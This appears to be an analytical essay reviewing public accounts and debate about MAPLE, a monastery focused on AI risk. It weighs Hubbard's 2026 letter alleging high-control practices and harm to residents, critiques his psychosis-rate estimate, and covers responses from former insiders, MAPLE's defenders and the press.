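Another reader did not see what was wrong with the public criticism, since Herschel's own post seemed to describe dangerous religious techniques that traumatise people for a plan that would not work. This is a good objection. Readers need to understand MAPLE's theory to judge whether the monastery can reduce the risk from AI, but not to find out whether trainees had panic attacks or whether leaders ignored their complaints.

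Herschel answers no to the first of those questions. He says MAPLE produces too few people with even a little saintliness, and its advanced students are too lopsided for him to trust it to train a vanguard. He thinks nobody at MAPLE, except probably one AI researcher, understands AI, or perhaps even the incentives behind it, well enough to do anything useful. He also says most religious revivals of the past two centuries achieved little beyond a few decades of fervour. MAPLE likes to cite the Quakers' role in ending slavery, but he is inclined to credit economic incentives for changes of that kind. He sees no plausible way for MAPLE to succeed in the time left.

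He also makes serious concessions about harm. His impression as a former insider is that MAPLE traumatises nearly all its members at least slightly, and sometimes a fair bit, though most arrive already traumatised and probably leave about as badly off as they came, or a little better. He calls MAPLE's methods of indoctrinating people and drawing them into spiritual commitments "obviously sketchy", and says that members find it hard to hold dissenting ideas because everyone behaves as if virtuous people already agreed. He nevertheless thinks MAPLE is right that modern culture is forgetting what joy and love are for, which is a large part of why he stayed so long.

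### Whether high stakes can justify harm

The commenter who thought that producing saints had never been a plausible plan also argued that the importance of preventing extinction cannot excuse hurting people who carry out an obviously weak strategy with almost no chance of preventing it. Herschel replied that many religious leaders and musicians did train in established institutions. He also described what enlightened graduates were supposed to do. They might use their wisdom to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, spread it through the technology industry, or somehow resolve the incentives that drive the AI race. He found the first idea mostly silly and the second unlikely, and he could offer no mechanism for the third.

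Another commenter called the trade-off "Pascal's abuser", after Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs any harm even if the reward is very improbable. By this reasoning, a tiny chance of saving humanity matters more than any harm to a few dozen trainees. But anyone with a story about extinction could use the same reasoning to excuse any abuse. A further commenter pointed out that if every small chance of saving the world matters so much, people should be extra careful to prevent harm to those who are trying to save it.

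Herschel said that the label felt a little like a caricature, but that it had exposed a gap in his explanation and that he might simply be wrong. He instead compared MAPLE to competitive bodybuilding, classical music training or founding a company, because it invites people to attempt something very hard with a small chance of an enormous payoff, knowing that the most common outcome is burnout and some psychological damage. He added that MAPLE does not tell people about the damage, though he said the same of his other examples.

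That addition greatly weakens the comparison, because the volunteers' knowledge of the risk was supposed to make the harm acceptable. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that MAPLE is "pretty careful about getting informed consent". MAPLE warns applicants that the programme may be wrong for vulnerable people, which is different from telling everyone that they will probably leave burnt out. A commenter on the 2026 letter made a better case for the military analogy, saying that many recruits want an institution to take control of their lives and turn them into someone else. The commenter thought the issue was whether a person wants this particular teacher or system to shape them, which is often hard to judge from inside, and that MAPLE did not look great from some distance.

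The commenter who had doubted the plan also suggested that MAPLE could recruit more safely by appealing to people who had always wanted to join a monastery and happened to care about extinction, instead of promising recruits a huge impact. The commenter thought such a group might be more relaxed, and might be alarmed by signs of harm rather than justify them. Herschel's argument had made the commenter more worried about MAPLE because, in the commenter's view, believing that the mission could save the world was a source of pressure.

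### A former AI fellow and a former head of admissions

Someone who had stayed at MAPLE as an AI fellow replied more sympathetically. The fellow described MAPLE's product as an ideology, and said the trainees' own fame or skill matters less than whether powerful people adopt it. MAPLE is still designing what the fellow called a trustworthy religion, and would later offer it to "cyborgs", people who build AI closely into their work and thinking. If AI develops gradually, the fellow expects these people to become far more capable than everyone else, but also lonelier and more confused, and so open to a new source of meaning. The future would then depend on how wise and compassionate they are.

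The fellow also argued that the danger from AI is partly a coordination problem, since companies feel trapped in a race, and that religions have long helped people coordinate on a large scale. This argument answers the objection that a few virtuous monks would lack power, but it includes no evidence that powerful people would convert and does not address the harm to trainees. The fellow wanted tests that could prove the underlying claims wrong.

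The former admissions director was more concerned with who should train at MAPLE. In a comment that a reader copied into the discussion of *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, he wrote that he generally advises people against the training and recommends it only in very rare cases. He thinks trainees need a fairly secure attachment style, meaning they can rely on other people without constant fear of losing them, and that many seekers, perhaps most, lack it. In his view, these seekers come because they have nowhere else to go, or because they see in Forall an authority they do not find in themselves. He says MAPLE does not know how to work with such people and can leave them worse off.

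He was grateful for his time there, and thought he had benefited because he was sceptical of authority and had plenty of friends and mentors outside. He considered the sleep schedule broadly normal for intensive Buddhist training, and said there were similar or worse stories of harm from other Zen centres in the United States and Japan. He thought the trouble at MAPLE came partly from combining that schedule with an intense focus on existential risk. Young's first limit had concerned the same subject, and alumni interviewed in 2022 had also raised it, although Hubbard is the public source for both reports.

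The director had heard that the Goenka centres, a worldwide network of silent meditation retreats, screen applicants with complicated decision trees and several phone calls. He thought MAPLE's training was far more intense and its screening much cruder. He accepted part of the blame, because he had run admissions for some of the period, and said the problem was not easy to solve. He concluded that "Stay Away" was probably good advice for most people.

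## The July 2026 letter and the answers to it

In his letter of July 2026, signed "Sky", Hubbard goes further than the former admissions director's advice and says he no longer thinks that joining MAPLE is in anyone's interest. While he lived there, newcomers sometimes asked him whether they could trust the place, and he said yes. He now apologises to them.

In three and a half years, he attended 26 retreats of one or two weeks and two solitary retreats of 39 and 77 days. He has also talked in depth with dozens of former residents and apprentices. About half of the quotations in the letter come from recordings or writings that he links to, and the rest come from memory. He says he remembers most of those clearly and that a few are close paraphrases, but they were nearly three years old or older when he published the letter.

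Hubbard also credits MAPLE with lifelong friendships, freedom from old addictions and deep spiritual experiences, and says he saw other residents become less anxious, more focused and physically healthier. He calls going there the best decision he ever made, and leaving the second best. He is still grateful to Forall and doesn't want readers to see him as a villain.

Hubbard discloses that friends covered his living costs during the months he worked full-time on the letter. Two of them help run LessWrong, and one of those two read many drafts. Aella and Alegra also commented on drafts. Hubbard says he formed his view long before anyone supported him. The funding doesn't change what is on the recordings, but the letter is not independent of MAPLE's earlier critics or of the forum where people debated it.

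### The BITE model and Hubbard's evidence

Hubbard organises his account around the BITE model, a checklist by Steven Hassan, a counsellor who left the Unification Church and has spent decades helping people leave similar groups. The model covers how such groups control their members' behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions. Hubbard mostly writes "high-control group" instead of "cult", because he thinks people often use "cult" to dehumanise leaders and dismiss real benefits. He argues that the practices reinforce one another, and his case doesn't depend on any one incident. For instance, a tired trainee who doubts the teacher has little free time or outside contact to help work out whether the doubt is justified.

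Under behaviour, Hubbard describes the timetable, the dress code and the short nights, but concedes that the stricter monasteries of Japan and some in the United States have similar rules. He finds the pressure to commit and to raise money more unusual. In one of MAPLE's published tales, Forall says that once people begin the training, "you either achieve your aim, or die", though this may be a figure of speech. According to Hubbard, two or three times a year nearly everyone, including apprentices who had arrived only days before, had to go through their phone contacts and ask the most likely donors for money. The group then celebrated the successful pitches, including one to a resident's grandmother.

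The best evidence on information comes from MAPLE's quarterly report for autumn 2025, which describes a "benevolent surveillance system" that uses hard data to strengthen practice. Hubbard says that MAPLE times residents' chores and posts the results publicly, and that a microphone now records the private interviews with Forall. MAPLE says the microphone is for convenience, since students used to bring their own recorders and now receive the file by email. Hubbard worries that leaders could use the recordings against people who leave. He doesn't report a case of this, and MAPLE installed the microphone after he left.

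He also puts MAPLE's treatment of departures under this heading. In another tale, Forall tells a resident that someone who is leaving has "taken your love, and betrayed you", and that the departure was calculated to make everyone lose faith in each other. Hubbard says this person had offered to stay for several weeks to hand over their work, but the leaders told them to pack and go within 24 hours. If that is right, the tale, which Forall edits himself like the others, gave readers a badly misleading account of a former member.

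On thought, Hubbard quotes Forall's statement in the summer 2025 report that only a tiny fraction of organisations could solve global problems, and that "Maybe that's just one organization." He also quotes a resident who called the word "cult" a "psyop to discredit all alternatives" on Reddit. These quotations show what MAPLE believes about itself, not that it controls what residents think. Hubbard's account of his own thinking is better evidence of such control. He says that he and others treated distrust of Forall as a delusion and turned their attention to their breath whenever it arose. He also says that people who regained their trust seldom did so because Forall had answered their concerns.

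On emotion, Hubbard cites a recording of a talk Forall gave in October 2020 at a three-day retreat at OAK for five young professionals, most of them new to meditation. Forall told them that Hitler had done much less harm than modern people do, that they should be ashamed, and that anyone who was not "horrified right now at yourself" was not listening. Hubbard says the organisation had not screened them for mental health problems, and he remembers the next day's three-hour talk as nothing but praise and love. He compares this with Hassan's account of recruitment, in which a group first breaks down a person's sense of who they are, then presses new beliefs on them, and finally makes the new identity stick by offering them a place to belong. He recalls the director saying a year later that Forall was deliberately planning another beginners' retreat in the same order. The claim about Forall's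 intentions is second-hand, but even without it, the recorded talk was harsh for an audience made up mostly of beginners.

Hubbard's most serious claims go beyond the checklist. He reports that Forall has repeatedly said his purpose in life from about age nine to nineteen was to kill every human being to protect other species, until he settled on awakening all beings instead. A recording of Forall describing those years supports this. Hubbard also says that Forall still considers such killing ethically defensible, and that Forall once asked a roomful of residents whether it would be acceptable for the training to traumatise 20%, 50% or 100% of them. Herschel, who was not in the room, said Forall did not yet talk that way when Herschel was at MAPLE, though Herschel himself had argued for accepting some harm.

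### The psychosis estimate

Hubbard is in contact with more than a dozen people who had a year of mental health problems after MAPLE or who are still seeking help, mainly to deal with their time there. He knows five former residents who had suicidal thoughts, one of whom survived an attempt. He also knows five others who he believes went through some kind of psychosis during or after the training.

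He divides five cases from this last group, over about five years, by the roughly thirty-five people who lived at MAPLE in his time, and gets a rate of 14%. He compares this with a lifetime rate of about 3% among American adults.

The main problem with the rate is that it is based on thirty-five people, the number living at MAPLE at any one time. Residents came and went, and each newcomer was another person who might have become ill. If 100 people had lived there over the five years, an invented number, the rate would fall to 5%. With about 167 people it would be 3%, the same as the national figure. Hubbard writes that many hundreds of people have spent months or years at MAPLE since it opened, so the total for the five years was probably well above thirty-five.

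The time spans distort the comparison in the other direction. The 3% is a lifetime risk, while Hubbard's cases happened within about five years. If the risk were spread evenly over fifty adult years, only 0.3% of people would have a first episode in any five, and five cases among 100 people would be more than fifteen times the expected number. But psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and most residents were in their twenties and thirties, so the right figure for comparison is higher than 0.3%, though still much lower than 3%.

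Two further problems are harder to correct for. First, Hubbard is not a clinician, and he says he isn't certain about every case and that others would disagree about some. If the national figure counts only diagnosed illness and his count uses a looser standard, the two can't be compared directly. He also thinks he missed some cases, which would make his count too low. Second, people who seek out a very demanding monastery may differ from the general public before they arrive. Herschel thinks most of them are already traumatised. A fairer comparison would be with people of similar age and history who did long retreats elsewhere.

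The 14% is therefore not a usable estimate, and nobody has the data to calculate a better one. Hubbard's firmest evidence is that two of the five people needed involuntary hospital treatment. That is worrying in such a small community even without a percentage, but it does not prove that the training was the cause.

### The replies from MAPLE

Hubbard had invited Forall, or someone formally representing MAPLE, to respond to the substance of the letter. MAPLE published an official response on LessWrong and on its Substack, Inside Maple. In November a resident of more than five years and former head of operations followed with a personal defence. Goldenberg (2026), in *The Case for MAPLE*, first argues that a fundamental bias in the human mind keeps producing existential risks, and that people who work on those risks neglect this bias. Goldenberg discovered the rationalists when invited to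 a CFAR workshop and thought they were on to something important, but concluded that their methods were insufficient. Goldenberg then argues that the remedy is the spiritual attainment cultivated by monastic traditions, especially Buddhist ones, and that the present age needs a new monastery able to deal with problems such as AI. Finally, Goldenberg argues that MAPLE is doing a great job of being that monastery, and that the harsh criticisms are "spurious or confused".

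Goldenberg asks readers not to skip ahead, because the answers to Hubbard depend on the first two steps. Anyone who doubts the theory will therefore find the defence hard to accept. Even someone who accepts the theory could want the new monastery to be a different one, where fewer people leave in distress. Goldenberg deserves the same attention as Hubbard as a witness, having seen the monastery from the inside for longer and more recently. Goldenberg also plans to leave within months, wants nothing further from MAPLE, and expects that the post could hurt job prospects. But as a former head of operations, Goldenberg helped to run the place that Hubbard criticises.

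Goldenberg had already challenged Hubbard in the comments under the letter, partly over the term "cyborgregores" (also spelled "cybregores"). An egregore is a kind of collective mind that emerges from a group, and a cyborgregore is one that involves AI systems. Hubbard had presented it as a semi-supernatural deity that Forall claimed to have contacted. Goldenberg objected that this made a mystical being out of a useful word for something that clearly needs a name.

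Hubbard said he had reviewed his evidence and seriously considered retracting the passage. He agreed that people can discuss the idea without mysticism, but said that Forall doesn't. According to Hubbard, Forall told the community that he had read this collective mind while in samadhi, a state of deep meditative absorption, and that the AI systems were "definitely suffering". Another commenter cited one of MAPLE's published tales in support. Its narrator says a trained mind "can merge with or encompass other minds", then describes merging with the mind of "the algorithm", or cybregor, and being unable to let go of it fully. A third commenter asked through what medium Forall was supposed to have made contact, because the answer would determine whether "supernatural" was the right word.

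Hubbard changed "deity" to "entity" but kept "semi-supernatural". He explained that the thing is partly an ordinary emergent phenomenon, like a flock of birds, and partly a being with feelings that a meditator can supposedly reach. The tale suggests he was right about how people at MAPLE use the word.

He conceded more about ordination, accepting that readers could take one of his sentences to refer to lay ordination, which does not make a person a monk. He also toned down a description of the two people who joined the board after the 2023 complaint. He had originally called both loyal former students. The revised passage says only that one was a former executive director who had studied with Forall for years, though the older wording remains elsewhere in the letter. None of these corrections affects his main claims.

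### Does the checklist assume its conclusion?

Herschel had complained in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* that public criticism of the monastery was mostly unhelpful. He wrote of Hubbard's letter that its factual claims seemed broadly true as far as he knew, though many details were new to him and he disliked some of the tone and implications. His support is among the more useful the letter received, because he is a former insider who disagrees with its argument.

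He disagreed with the framework. He said the literature on cults would condemn MAPLE's methods even if they were appropriate, so using it more or less assumes the conclusion. He thought MAPLE's behaviour was largely reasonable if one accepts its view that society faces extinction by its own doing. Another commenter replied that this is true of nearly any group, since even genuine cults probably act reasonably given their own beliefs, and gave the example of Heaven's Gate, whose members died in a mass suicide in 1997. Someone who had had a terrible experience at MAPLE answered that critics could easily have argued with Heaven's Gate on its own terms, by denying that death would get anyone aboard a spaceship. This person wanted Hubbard to say either that Forall is wrong about imminent doom, or that he is right but handles it badly. The commenter thought this would make MAPLE look no better,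 but would let readers recognise another organisation that held the same belief and dealt with it well.

Herschel is right that the BITE model can identify control but cannot show whether it is justified. An early bell and a dress code are weak evidence of harm, because a harmless monastery would have them too. It is harder to see why the mission would require leaders to disparage people who leave, or to ignore a review they commissioned. One commenter wanted Hubbard to separate more carefully what is normal in monasteries from what is not, but still concluded that Forall should step back from teaching and leadership for a time. Hubbard had made part of that comparison. He has visited four other monasteries and has since sat a 90-day retreat under another teacher, which did not destabilise him, unlike his two solitary retreats at MAPLE.

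Another defence is that people at MAPLE sincerely want to reduce the risk from AI, so what looks like a cult may have another origin. A commenter objected that fear of AI is known to unsettle people. It can make them less sure that they deserve rest and free time, less interested in hobbies and ordinary work, and less confident that common-sense morality still applies. Sincere fear could then lead people to behave as a manipulative leader would want. Hubbard acknowledges that the dangers MAPLE talks about are real, but says that the monastery amplifies the fear and uses it coercively.

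### Do the methods serve the mission?

Some readers took MAPLE's aims seriously and asked whether the training could achieve them. One thought it obvious that the dynamics Hubbard describes could not produce good research on AI safety, or progress on most other intellectual tasks. The commenter invited defenders to explain why the strategy suits the stated goals, or which goal the critics had misunderstood. The commenter added that the same problem would apply to another goal, such as designing a new political system, because that also takes clear and independent thought.

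This criticism avoids Herschel's objection because it is based on MAPLE's own purposes. It also fits Hubbard's account of exhausted people doing demanding intellectual work under a leader who told them he didn't want their ideas until they were on the board. MAPLE's stated goals include a superintelligent AI, which weakens the possible defence that the monastery means to produce wisdom and leave the research to others. Another reader asked whether MAPLE planned to pursue that goal by hiring AI researchers or buying computing clusters, and over what period.

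Another commenter doubted that such arguments would change anything, because Forall seemed oblivious to the mismatch between means and ends. The commenter thought outsiders could only help current residents leave and reduce the number of people who join.

Another reader blamed religion, asking whether anybody would obey a stranger who made the same demands as Forall. They thought a forum devoted to clear thinking should have rejected his spiritual claims long ago. A second reader replied that many Western versions of Buddhism have dropped the supernatural, and said that through meditation they had noticed things in their own mind that Buddhists had described. A third was wary of intensive practice in particular, because it often aims to dismantle parts of a person's values or sense of agency, which don't automatically return. That concern would also apply to a monastery with a much gentler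 teacher.

The first two commenters both asked Hubbard to do more work. Another commenter agreed with their requests and had a few more, but found it annoying that someone could spend months writing up a traumatic experience and get homework in return. Readers had also asked Alegra for more detail in 2021, and what she added persuaded several of them. Such requests can improve the evidence, but the people who say they were harmed usually have to do the work.

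### Press attention and a smaller monastery

A New Yorker reporter had visited MAPLE before Hubbard published the letter. Hubbard says the monastery expected a hit piece and sent out a newsletter, with articles, audio and video by different members, that portrayed the reporter as an evangelist for the "mainstream cult". The article, by Sam Kriss, came out in November 2026. The catalogue entry for it, ponder's *The Buddhist A.I. Sect That Wants to Take Over Silicon Valley*, has a summary that calls MAPLE's secret mission "much stranger" than its public promise to teach people how to live with AI.

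LiFO's *Μια σέχτα στην Αμερική θέλει να σώσει την ανθρωπότητα από το AI* (2026), a Greek article from the end of the month, also calls MAPLE a sect and reports that it went viral after Forall warned that AI threatens human consciousness. Yet its picture caption presents Forall as an increasingly important guide to "awakened" leadership. Such publicity may attract recruits as well as put them off.

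Hubbard says only about ten people live at MAPLE full time, down from about thirty-five at its peak, and that it loses members faster than it can replace them. He has not lived there since 2023 and doesn't say how he got the figure. He believes control has tightened as the community has shrunk. According to MAPLE's winter 2024 report, Forall planned to teach five evenings a week, and Hubbard says the daily free period has gone from two and a half hours to two.

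A commenter who had met three people from MAPLE also suspected that it had become worse. Two of them were still heavily involved and seemed to think in very odd ways, and one of these two treated disagreement as a sign of discomfort with the truth. The third, who had stayed there many years earlier, seemed fine and remembered Forall taking blunt feedback into account. Three people is a very small sample, and the two who seemed odd may have been that way before they arrived.

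Hubbard has also written to the board asking about conflicts of interest, any confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, and how it plans to address his concerns. He says Forall's fellow board members include a philosopher of education and a resident of about five years whose husband is MAPLE's executive director.
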